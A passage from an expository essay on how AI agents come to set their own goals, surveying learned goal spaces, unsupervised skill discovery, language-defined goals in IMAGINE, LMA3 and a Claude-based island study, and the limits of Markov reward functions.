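The tool-using robots and XLand are now historical examples, but researchers still use fixed outcome spaces to explore complicated systems. These spaces suit scientists who know what they want to measure but not which settings will produce interesting results. Forestier and colleagues mention an early case from chemistry, in which an IMGEP varied the recipe for oil droplets in water and found many droplet behaviors.

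*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) applies the method to a relative of Lenia, the simulated grid on which CARL was trained. The goals are target values for a chosen set of metrics, including measures of evolutionary activity and of entropy at several scales. To see how varied the results were, the researchers divided each metric into five ranges and counted the combinations of ranges that their simulations reached. The IMGEP reached 576 combinations, compared with 205 for randomly chosen settings.

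CARL (2026) also draws its goals from ranges that its researchers set. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) describes a related search that archives descriptions of the best-scoring simulated worlds and makes randomly altered copies of successful ones. The search favours worlds that behave in novel and diverse ways, so its results depend on what the descriptions record.

The Flow-Lenia result has a similar limitation. The IMGEP aimed at different values of the chosen metrics, and the researchers measured its success with the same metrics. The comparison shows that aiming at varied targets covers the chosen space better than random search. The comparison could not reveal a strange new pattern if its values on every metric matched those of a familiar one.

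## Goal spaces the agent learns from experience

Engineers chose the measurements and predicates that define goals for the tool-using robots, XLand and the Flow-Lenia search. An agent can instead learn from data which features of the world its goals will describe. No engineer writes down those features, so premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that the designer fixed the space, becomes harder to defend, although learning the features does not yet make the agent their author.

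### Compressing images into goals

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. Because the list is short, it can hold only the features that help most with rebuilding, such as the position of an object that moves a lot. The possible lists make up a latent goal space, a space whose dimensions a network learned from data. An agent can use any point in it as a target.

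In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) built what they describe as the first goal exploration system of this kind. Before exploring, their agent, a simulated arm with seven joints, received small images of a ball in random places. In one version, an autoencoder compressed each image to ten numbers. The encoder then stayed frozen while the arm explored much as the tool-using robots did, except that its targets and outcomes were points in the learned space.

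The researchers compared this with an arm whose goals were the ball's true coordinates, and measured how evenly each arm spread the ball over the area it could reach. Nearly all the learned spaces did about as well as the coordinates or better. In one pair of runs, the arm with a learned space found about 2,400 movements that shifted the ball, compared with about 1,600 for the arm with coordinates.

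This shows that a network can replace the engineer's measurements, but it is a weak example of an agent setting its own goals. The experimenters had placed the ball in each image and left out the arm, so only the ball's position varied. Any network that compressed these images well had to encode that position, which an engineer would also have chosen. If the experimenters had moved a block instead, the arm's goals would have been about the block.

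In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) let the robot produce its own goal images. Their method, RIG, first moves an arm at random in front of a camera and trains a variational autoencoder on the pictures. The autoencoder encodes each picture as a list of numbers, and a penalty during training keeps these lists close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from that distribution usually decodes to a plausible picture. RIG uses these draws as goals. It also uses the encoder, e, to describe the scene to the policy and to compute the reward, r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, where s is the current image and g is the goal. Distance between raw images would work poorly because two similar arrangements of objects can differ in many pixels.

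A real robot trained this way learned to push a puck using only camera images. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target, versus 14.9 cm for a robot that used hindsight relabelling and compared raw pixels.

With RIG, the arm with the ball could also adopt an accidental pile of blocks as a goal, which it could not do before. This is possible because the pile would appear in the camera image and the encoder keeps training on new images. The arm still could not take "a pile anywhere on the table" as its goal, because the reward compares whole scenes.

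Colas and colleagues classify RIG's reward function as pre-defined, even though its goal embedding is learned. That seems only partly right. The engineers wrote the distance formula, which they chose because it worked better than an alternative with a neater justification in probability theory. But what the distance measures depends on the learned encoder.

### Practising what rarely happens

A robot that moves at random seldom opens a door, so the door is closed in nearly all the images it collects and nearly all the goals it samples. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in tests of RIG, whose imagined goals always showed the door closed and often showed the puck in its starting position.

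The remedy is to give rare images more weight when training the network. An image's weight is q(s)^α, where q(s) is the network's estimate of how common the image is and α is a negative number the designer picks. Suppose 90% of images show a closed door and 10% show an open one. With α = −1, the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so each kind of image has the same total weight. With α = −0.5, images of closed doors would still have 75% of the total weight.

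With Skew-Fit, the robot began to open a real door occasionally after three hours and succeeded almost every time after five and a half. With plain RIG, it only started to do so after five. Pong and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the goals become evenly spread over all valid states, even though the agent doesn't initially know which states are valid. One condition is that each state has some chance of turning up during the agent's attempts.

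### How far past experience limits the goals

Colas and colleagues say that when a network trained on past experience supplies the goals, the agent can only draw them from within the convex hull of goals it has already encountered. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. They think this restriction drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour, and they contrast such agents with a system that invents goals by recombining sentences.

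The claim is too strong if taken literally. If an agent has seen the ball only at the left and right edges of the table, its goal space may still have a point between those two that represents the ball in the middle. That point would be a new goal inside the hull. Some samplers also pick goals outside the hull. The one in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) draws goals uniformly from a box around all the outcomes so far. If those outcomes filled a disc, the box would be a square, and about 21% of it would lie outside the disc.

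It also matters which experience the hull surrounds. Péré and colleagues showed their arm the ball all over a square, but the arm could move the ball only within a disc inside that square. Its goals stayed within what it had been shown, and often lay beyond anywhere it had moved the ball. This helped for the same reason that random targets helped the tool-using robots.

The range of goals an agent can set can also grow. In one simplified experiment by Pong and colleagues, an agent started in one of four connected rooms and reached its goals almost exactly, so it could not explore by accident. When it drew goals evenly from past experience, it stayed mostly near the start. With Skew-Fit, it set increasingly distant goals until it had covered all four rooms.

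The kinds of goal available to the agent are still limited. The learned dimensions describe how past images differed, so a goal further along one of them takes a familiar difference to a greater extreme. If no block ever moved in the training images, no dimension will track a block's position, however far outside the hull the agent samples.

### Skills without target images

Unsupervised skill discovery doesn't use a target image. The best-known method is DIAYN, named after the paper *Diversity is All You Need* by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018). In DIAYN, a skill is a policy together with a fixed code, z, which can be a number from 1 to 50.

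1. The program draws a skill number at random and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy receives that number along with the current state, and acts.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates how likely it is that each skill produced it.
4. The agent earns the reward r = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of having drawn that skill.
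5. The discriminator trains to identify skills better, and the policy trains to reach states that make them easier to identify.

With 50 equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.02 and −log p(z) is about 3.91. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct skill, log q(z|s) is about −0.11, so the agent's reward is about 3.81 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The reward would reach its maximum of 3.91 if the discriminator were certain of the correct skill, and would be 0 if it could only guess. The full method also rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can, which helps make the skills distinct because each has to remain recognizable despite the randomness.

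Simulated bodies learned a wide range of movements this way. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. In several standard test environments, one of the learned skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

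DIAYN fits the definition of a goal as a pair, with the skill number as the embedding and the discriminator as the goal-achievement function. Colas and colleagues count it among the few complete autotelic systems because it learns both. Its goals are unusual because "do skill 17" refers to no particular future state at the start of training. The agent is rewarded when the discriminator can recognize the skill from its behavior, and training determines whether that behavior becomes a backflip, a hop or something else.

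The designer still sets the number of skills, writes the objective and decides what the discriminator sees. That last choice can change the skills a great deal. If the discriminator sees only the ant's centre of mass, the ant learns different ways of moving around and gets no reward for striking different poses. The designers also fixed the odds of drawing each skill, because an earlier method that learned them soon drew only a handful of skills. Skills that were already distinct came up more often and got more practice, while the rest never improved. The agent ended up with more varied goals because the designers made this choice for it.

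### Tasks that the skills cannot serve

DIAYN is one of several methods that learn skills by maximizing mutual information, which here measures how much an observer learns about the skill from the states it visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which tasks such skills can solve. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting for less. A reward function gives each state a value, and some policies divide their time among the states in a way that earns the most reward.

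Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a bedroom and a hallway. Its possible behaviours are these three and any mixture of them:

| Behaviour | Kitchen | Bedroom | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Maximizing mutual information makes A and B the robot's skills, each with probability one half, and gives C a probability of zero, even though C is the best behaviour for anyone who wants the robot in the hallway. This happens because skills score well when they are far from the average behaviour, which here is 45%, 45% and 10%. A and B each differ from this average by about 0.31 nats, but C differs by only 0.04.

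Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in general, these methods miss some optimal policies no matter how many skills they learn, and that beyond a certain number, extra skills duplicate existing ones. Every skill the methods do find is optimal for some reward function.

They also prove, more favourably, that the average behaviour of the skills is the best place to start if an opponent will choose the hardest possible reward function and the agent is penalized for moving away from its starting behaviour. The proof assumes an idealized way of adapting that ignores how the agent would collect the data. Still, it suggests that these skills are more useful as preparation for unknown tasks than as a complete list of things worth doing. The robot has no skill for the hallway because of the objective its designers chose, although none of them decided to leave the hallway out.

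### Rewarding distance

Another weakness of DIAYN's objective is that it gives the agent little reward for making its skills more different. In the worked case, the agent already earns 97% of the maximum reward when the discriminator assigns 90% probability to the correct skill. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that skills can fully satisfy such an objective while hardly differing, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart, so fifty slightly different ways of raising an arm might be enough.

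METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2024) rewards distance instead. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) gives METRA's reward as r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, where φ is a learned encoder, s and s′ are successive states, and z is now a direction in the encoder's latent space. If z is (1, 0) and a step moves the encoded state by (0.8, 0.6), the agent earns 0.8. A constraint limits each step to moving the encoded state by at most 1. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance the encoded state moves in direction z, so slightly raising an arm earns almost nothing, and an agent can earn 100 only by ending in a state at least 100 steps from where it started.

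Two related methods are LSD, which uses the ordinary distance between states, and CSD, which uses a distance that accounts for how controllable the changes between states are. In both, the designer decides what makes two outcomes different, and the network finds outcomes that differ in that way.

Each of these decisions excludes some behaviors. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* shows that repetitive motions earn a total reward of zero under METRA because they return to their starting state. An arm trained with METRA would therefore earn no net reward for tapping a ball in waltz time. For this reason, the paper keeps a DIAYN-style objective and ties its skills to reference motions, so people supply examples of what the agent should be able to do.

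Other successors change what a skill can specify or what input the policy receives. METRA always gives a larger step a higher reward, so its skills tend to move as fast as possible. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* describes a variant whose reward is highest when the step matches z in both length and direction, so a shorter z calls for a slower movement. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) replaces the policy's raw state input with a second learned description, which holds the information that φ leaves out. These changes may well make the skills more useful, but people made them after seeing what earlier agents had failed to learn.

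### A goal space that splits

The systems so far each have one latent space. Etcheverry and colleagues tested how this limits exploration in Lenia, CARL's simulated grid. They built five goal spaces, three from hand-designed features and two from learned ones, and ran an exploring agent in each. Every agent, including those with learned features, found very diverse patterns as measured in its own space but much less diverse ones as measured in the others.

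Their alternative, HOLMES, adds new goal spaces as it explores. It starts with a single variational autoencoder and keeps training it on the patterns the agent discovers. When the autoencoder's reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES freezes it and sorts its patterns into two clusters. Each cluster gets a new autoencoder, which can reuse features from the old one but learns its own dimensions. HOLMES sends each later pattern to the branch it resembles, and branches can split again. A branch of compact, creature-like patterns can therefore learn ways of comparing them that would be useless for the stripes and spots in another branch.

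The agent picks one of the newest spaces at random and draws a goal from it. In another version, the search pauses after each split so that a person can score the branches, and the agent then favours those with high scores. The researchers simulated this person and found that very little feedback was enough to steer the search towards either compact patterns or textures.

HOLMES produces new goal spaces as well as new goals, which makes it a simple case of second-order goal generation. But its autoencoders receive only the final image of each 200-step run, so none of these spaces can contain a goal about how a pattern moves.

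### Who chose the dimensions?

HOLMES is the best case for calling the agent an author. Nobody chose the dimensions of its goal spaces or the number of spaces. Both depended on the patterns the agent had found while pursuing its earlier goals. Premise 1 is therefore false for HOLMES if it means that a designer specified the goal space.

A sceptic can reply that the designers specified the learned goal space indirectly, through the architecture, the data and the loss (the error that training reduces). The loss alone has a large influence. RIG's autoencoder adds up errors over all the pixels, so a big robot arm contributes more to the loss than a small puck, regardless of which would make the more interesting goal. DIAYN also offers some evidence for the sceptic's view, because Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed does not noticeably affect which skills the agent learns.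 If agents with different histories learn much the same skills, the simulated body and the objective explain those skills better than anything particular to one agent.

This reply proves less than the sceptic needs. If setting up a learning process counts as fixing everything that comes out of it, premise 1 is true of any machine anyone builds, even one that examined its goals and replaced them for good reasons. We would then learn nothing from the premise about learned goal spaces in particular.

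The argument for authorship also has a gap, because nobody may have chosen the dimensions, just as nobody designed the boulder's gullies. An agent would have a better claim to authorship if it shaped the space for its own purposes, for example by ignoring the ball's colour because colour didn't affect anything it was trying to do. An autoencoder instead keeps whatever reduces its error. The narrower version of premise 2, about agents whose options and standard both come from someone else, still partly applies to HOLMES. The designer no longer simply sets its options, but still sets the standard that shapes them, which the agent cannot question.

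METRA learns its skills before it has any task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), by contrast, describes Wayfarer, a video game agent that learns its skills and its representation while it plays. The choices Wayfarer makes in pursuit of the task affect what it experiences, and it learns new skills from that experience, which change what it can choose to do. Its purposes therefore shape its options, but its main purpose, doing well at the game, came from outside the agent.

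## Goals stated in ordinary language

An agent with a learned goal space cannot aim to move a block if it has never seen one move. Language does not have this limit, because it can describe things that have never happened. No lamp has ever grown, but any English speaker can say what would count as carrying out the instruction "Grow the red lamp." Researchers have therefore built agents that state their goals in words, at first in a toy language of about fifty words and more recently in ordinary English.

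### New goals from old sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that moves around a flat simulated world. Each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus or a sofa. The agent can go to a place, grasp an object, or make an animal or plant grow. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water.

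Another program plays the part of a parent, and the two interact as follows.

1. The agent picks a sentence as its goal, and the partner puts the objects it will need into the scene.
2. The agent acts, and the partner describes what happened, for example that the agent grasped a red cat.
3. The agent adds these descriptions to its list of known goals.
4. The agent trains a reward function on them. The final scene counts as a success for every sentence the partner used and as a failure for every known sentence the partner left out.
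5. The agent forms new goals by swapping words, practises them and scores itself with the learned reward function.

The swaps depend on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. An agent that knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even though the partner has never mentioned growing a tree.

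The researchers tested the agents on 64 achievable goals that the partner never described. Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for those that did not. Most of these goals involved growing plants. The partner had described only animals growing, so the agents at first brought plants food as often as water. But the reward function used each object's change in size, and it rewarded only the attempts with water. Agents that practised their invented goals learned to bring water more often.

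Agents that invented goals and heard a partner's descriptions in only 10% of episodes did about as well on the unheard goals as agents that always heard descriptions but invented nothing. The invented sentences had to make some sense, though, because random strings of known words produced no significant improvement.

### A thousand sentences and no new word

Suppose an agent knows 5 verbs, 10 adjectives and 20 nouns, and every goal has the form "push red cup". It can state 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 goals. Hearing 33 of them is enough to show which words are interchangeable: one sentence, 4 that change only its verb, 9 that change only its adjective and 19 that change only its noun. An agent that can swap several words at once could then build the other 967. IMAGINE changes one word at a time in a sentence it has heard, so it would need to hear more than 33.

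All 1,000 sentences use only words the agent has heard. If the agent also learned "and then", it could state a million two-part goals, but it still could not mention a spoon unless "spoon" was among its 20 nouns. Some of these two-part goals would specify the order of events, which XLand's formulas could not express.

IMAGINE had this limit. Its world contained flowers, but the partner never used the word "flower" when describing what happened, so the agent could not form any of the eight test goals about flowers. It could form the other 56. Its swaps produced 136 new sentences, and the 80 that were not test goals were either ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

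The researchers wrote IMAGINE's partner, whose vocabulary limited the possible goals. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that the designer fixed the goal space, is therefore true of IMAGINE in much the same way as it is of XLand.

### A language model as the partner

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, replaced the scripted partner with ChatGPT, so no researcher had to write the vocabulary. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, a few tools and some furniture. The language model does three jobs:

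- After each attempt, it lists up to ten things the agent achieved, and these descriptions become goals.
- It proposes harder goals and breaks each one into two to four steps that the agent has already mastered.
- It reads the record of an attempt and judges whether the agent achieved the goal.

Because the judge reads the whole record, LMA3's goals can depend on what happened along the way, unlike those of the arm with the ball. For example, LMA3 can aim to carry an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

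LMA3 found about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes, while the researchers' own list of goals for this kitchen had 69. The larger number overstates the variety, because two wordings of the same act count as two goals. When the researchers replaced simple examples in the prompt, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", the agent's goals became more varied and more abstract.

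Nearly all the harder goals the model proposed were recipes. Colas and colleagues say this is because the kitchen offers little else to do, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When the same model described past attempts, it came up with goals such as wasting food and packing potatoes into the dishwasher.

LMA3's goal space includes any goal about the kitchen that can be stated in English. In practice, the agent draws from a much narrower set, the goals that one language model tends to write in response to one prompt. The researchers use the model as a rough stand-in for human interests and common sense. The model may be a poor stand-in, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models choose goals differently from people.

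### Thirty hours on an island

LMA3 prompts its language model for goals. Cloos and colleagues designed their island study to see what a far more capable model would do without being asked for any. Each of their thirteen agents is an ordinary coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent receives the positions and colours of objects as text and has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Every hour, a program clears the agent's context and restores the island, so only files the agent has written carry over. The opening message is "Begin", and whenever the agent stops, an automatic message asks it to continue doing whatever it wants.

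Many of the agents' goals were challenges with no practical use. One agent set out to reach a height of 30 units, which has no significance on the island. Another attempted a "Grand Slam", its name for placing a cube on each of the eleven flat-topped hills within an hour. Agents also rested, sometimes answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

One agent drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. At the start of each hour, it checked the list of figures it had already made and chose a shape that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. In effect, it selected shapes for their novelty, although nobody had told it to avoid repeating one. Engineers wrote the selection criterion for the tool-using robots.

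This matters for the narrower version of premise 2, which applies only when someone else fixed both the options and the standard for choosing among them. English can express rules for choosing goals as well as goals, so an agent that works in English can adopt a standard, write it down and later revise it. The sceptic can reply that training gave the model its preference for completing a set, but must then trace the standard to that training, and no longer to a line of code that ranks the goals.

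### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals in turn, with an hour and a fresh island for each. They gave the same goals to thirteen agents with blank memories. Two of the goals involved the Spire, the island's highest point.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
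| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores; every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

Both groups used the same underlying model, so any difference had to come from the agents' notes. To test this, the researchers erased every mention of one belief from the files of each of three agents, then compared each edited agent with its original over five runs of each task.

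The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. One agent built six towers on average with its notes on this trick and two without them, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had written that blocks do not stack reliably when placed and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and erasing the note led to taller towers. The researchers chose these agents because of what was in their notes, so the results show that particular notes can help or hurt, but not how often they do.

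The third agent's notes described the technique that the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. A block thrown during a jump picks up some of the jump's speed and goes much higher. Without these notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. But without them it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

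Six of the thirteen agents discovered this technique. One had expected a block to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The agent guessed that its own upward speed had been added to the block's, and predicted that a throw made while falling would go lower than one made while standing. It tried this, and the block reached 16, compared with 20 from a standing throw. An AI coding assistant had added the effect while writing the simulator's code, though the researchers had never asked for it.

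False beliefs could also restrict an agent's goals. The agent that drew figures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto any raised platform, although other agents regularly did so by jumping. Its goal space still included climbing every hill on the island, because it could have written "climb the Spire" at any time, but its mistake had removed those goals from its support.

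### Taking away the curious character

A designer wrote the file that describes the agent as curious and easily bored, and this description might explain much of the behaviour, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file. They also cut the main instructions, which had called the agent a being living in its world, to a short note about its folder and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents did.

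This is good evidence that the description was not needed, though a moderate effect could go undetected in five runs scored against a fixed list of activities. The designers also left other influences in place. The agents still received messages asking them to continue, and their memory file still had a template that suggested labelling beliefs as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. That template might well lead an agent to start running experiments.

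The choice of model mattered much more than the file. The researchers gave the full instructions, including the curious character, to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. An AI judge counted about 38 episodes of play per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 15 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi. All these agents could express the same goals in English, so the differences came mainly from what each model's training had inclined it to do.

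### An agent that must choose a task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that must start each run by writing down a task, which it invents if the user has not supplied one. It then solves the task by writing and running code, and saves a summary for later runs. The agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small model, and its instructions encourage it to be curious.

The agent could have attempted almost any program, but it chose a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in language models' training data. The agent also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them. It looked through the files around it only when the instructions encouraged this, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly.

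The island agents chose far more varied goals without a stage that required them to set one. They also had a much stronger model, better-organized memory and a world full of objects, so the comparison does not show that such a stage makes goals less varied. It does show that requiring an agent to set a goal does little to make the goal original. Nachkov and colleagues accept that there is "no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's instructions and design always constrain what it will choose.

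### Knowing when a sentence has come true

A goal needs both a description of what to achieve and a way to score whether the agent has achieved it, and a sentence supplies only the description. For example, IMAGINE can adopt "go bottom top" as a target, but nothing it does could count as success.

Even a sensible goal is of limited use for learning if the agent cannot tell when it has achieved it. When Colas and colleagues separately tested the type of reward function IMAGINE uses, it scored 0.98 on familiar sentences and 0.64 on new ones, on a measure where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed successes lower the score. The agent therefore judged success much less reliably for goals it had invented than for goals it had heard.

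One way to avoid errors is to allow only goals that are easy to check. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does this in a text-based game where an agent learns to boil and freeze water. Each goal is a phrase, and the agent achieves it when the game's description of the room contains exactly those words. Exact matching prevents misreadings, but it excludes every goal that the game has no words for, such as a tidy kitchen. A simulated partner also determines which phrases the agent may add to its list.

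LMA3 accepts almost any sentence as a goal, but its judge makes mistakes. When Colas and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 attempts, it rejected 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures. These error rates cause trouble with difficult goals. If the agent achieves a goal in 10 of 1,000 attempts, the judge will accept about 9 of the successes and about 89 of the 990 failures, so roughly nine out of ten accepted attempts will be false. LMA3 also keeps only the shortest accepted sequence of actions for each goal, so a short failure can replace a longer sequence that worked. A goal written as executable code avoids this problem if the program can check the result directly.

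An agent on the island corrected its own test for juggling. It had written a program that counted a catch whenever the agent picked up a block. After ten apparent successes with two blocks, the agent recorded that it had mastered juggling and built a monument. Later it tried fifty cycles, and the program counted all fifty as successes in 2.4 seconds. A block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realized that it had been grabbing the blocks just after releasing them. It added a delay and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

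In this case the agent wrote its own goal-achievement function, noticed that the function did not measure what it meant by juggling, and replaced it. It could make this correction because it had a separate source of evidence, the time a block takes to fall. The arm with the ball had no way to check whether its 5 cm tolerance was appropriate. The agent that dismissed jumping made no similar check and kept its mistake.

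A sentence can still affect what an agent does when no test can check whether it achieved the goal. IMAGINE invented goals such as growing a piece of furniture. It could never achieve them, but inventing them led it to bring food and water to furniture more often, and so to try more things. The agent that built a heart in memory of its lost ring could check the position of every block, but nothing in the simulator could confirm that the heart was a memorial. Yet the idea of a memorial explains why the agent built a heart and why it did so just after losing the ring.

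## Goals written as programs or reward functions

A program can define a goal and test whether the agent has achieved it. It takes the record of what happened and returns a score, so an agent that writes programs could write its own goal-achievement function, R. For example, the arm with the ball could aim to tap it in waltz time, using a short program that compares the times between taps to score its attempts. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that designers cannot write reward functions in advance for tasks they have not anticipated. An agent that writes its own reward functions would not need designers to supply them for such tasks.

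Many programming languages are universal, meaning they can express anything a computer can calculate. If an agent can use any program in such a language as its goal, the designer seems to have ruled nothing out. This suggests a quick refutation of premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that the designer fixed the goal space.

The refutation treats three different claims about a goal as one. A goal is expressible if it can be written as a program in the language. It is reachable if the sampler has a realistic chance of producing that program. The agent would adopt it only if its selection criterion ranked the goal above the alternatives. Anyone who speaks English can express the goal of counting the blades of grass in a park, but few people would think of it and hardly any would adopt it.

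### Which goals a program can state

A goal language is expressively complete for a class of goals if it can express every goal in that class. No programming language is complete for the class of all goals, because there are more goals than programs.

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all programs in a numbered list, shortest first. If the agent's sensors give digital readings, we can also number the histories, which are the records of everything an agent has observed and done up to some moment. We can then define a goal for which history number n counts as a success exactly when program number n does not score that history as a success. This goal differs from program 1 on history 1, from program 2 on history 2, and so on, so no program expresses it. In mathematical terms, there are only countably many programs but uncountably many ways to divide infinitely many histories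 into successes and failures.

Some ordinary goals also can't be written as a program that checks for success. "Write a program that never stops running" is clear in English, and an agent could do it with a two-line loop. But by the halting theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program the agent might write, whether it will ever stop. A universal language can therefore express at most the goals whose success a computer can calculate.

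A program also has only the data it receives, so an arm that records only the ball's position still cannot check directly for a pile of blocks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in current robotics. When the available variables omit an important aspect of a task, a reward program can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Premise 1 therefore holds, though only in a weak form. A designer who gives an agent a programming language and a set of sensors fixes its goal space in one step, like the teacher who asks a child for any whole number. But this limit excludes only goals that no computer could check or that depend on things the agent cannot observe. It is hard to see why such a wide limit would show that the agent does not set its own goals. A sceptic who relies on premise 1 has to find a narrower one, either in how the agent computes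 its rewards or in how it picks among programs.

### A simple goal that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Many reinforcement-learning agents use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, for example on the current state and the agent's action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such rewards cannot express some very simple tasks.

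Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a button a and a button b, and its goal is to press the same button in both. It has four fixed policies, aa, bb, ab and ba. The reward for pressing a in room 1 is r₁(a), and so on. The table gives each policy's total reward for one visit to each room, first in general form and then under two particular reward functions.

| Policy | Total under any Markov reward | a earns 1, b earns 0 | 1 for repeating the last press |
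|---|---|---|---|
| aa | r₁(a) + r₂(a) | 2 | 2 |
| bb | r₁(b) + r₂(b) | 0 | 2 |
| ab | r₁(a) + r₂(b) | 1 | 0 |
| ba | r₁(b) + r₂(a) | 1 | 0 |

The totals for aa and bb together contain each of the four rewards once. So do the totals for ab and ba. Writing V for a policy's total, this means that

V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

If both matching policies beat both mixed ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible. So no Markov reward can express the goal. Giving later rewards less weight does not help, because it scales both sides in the same way.

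Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must press different buttons. They also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The researchers then generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express.

A reward can favor both matching policies over both mixed ones if it depends on the previous press as well as the current one. The last column of the table shows such a reward, which gives each matching policy 2 and each mixed policy 0. The proof no longer applies because the value of a press in room 2 depends on what the agent did in room 1. Abel and colleagues left out rewards of this kind, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them becomes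 difficult.

Several Markov rewards used together can also express goals that a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of them can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two rooms, one reward could add 1 for pressing a in room 1 and subtract 1 for pressing a in room 2, and a second reward could do the reverse. If the agent must keep both totals at 0 or above, a policy that presses a in only one room fails because it scores −1 on one of the rewards. Policies that press a in both rooms or in neither score 0 on both and meet the requirement.

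### When is a goal a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between them.

If the preferences meet the four standard conditions for rational choice under risk, then some utility function, u, gives every history a number that represents how good it is. A reward follows directly:

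r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest step, and h·t is the history with that step added. The reward for a step is how much it raises the history's utility. Suppose pressing a in both rooms has a utility of 1 and every shorter history has a utility of 0. Pressing a in the second room then earns 1 if the agent also pressed a in the first. The drawback is that the agent may need to remember its entire past to compute its reward.

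Bowling and colleagues introduce a fifth condition, which a Markov reward requires. It says that an earlier step may weaken a preference between two continuations but not reverse it. The goal in the two rooms breaks this condition, because pressing a in room 2 is the better choice if the agent pressed a earlier and the worse choice if it pressed b.

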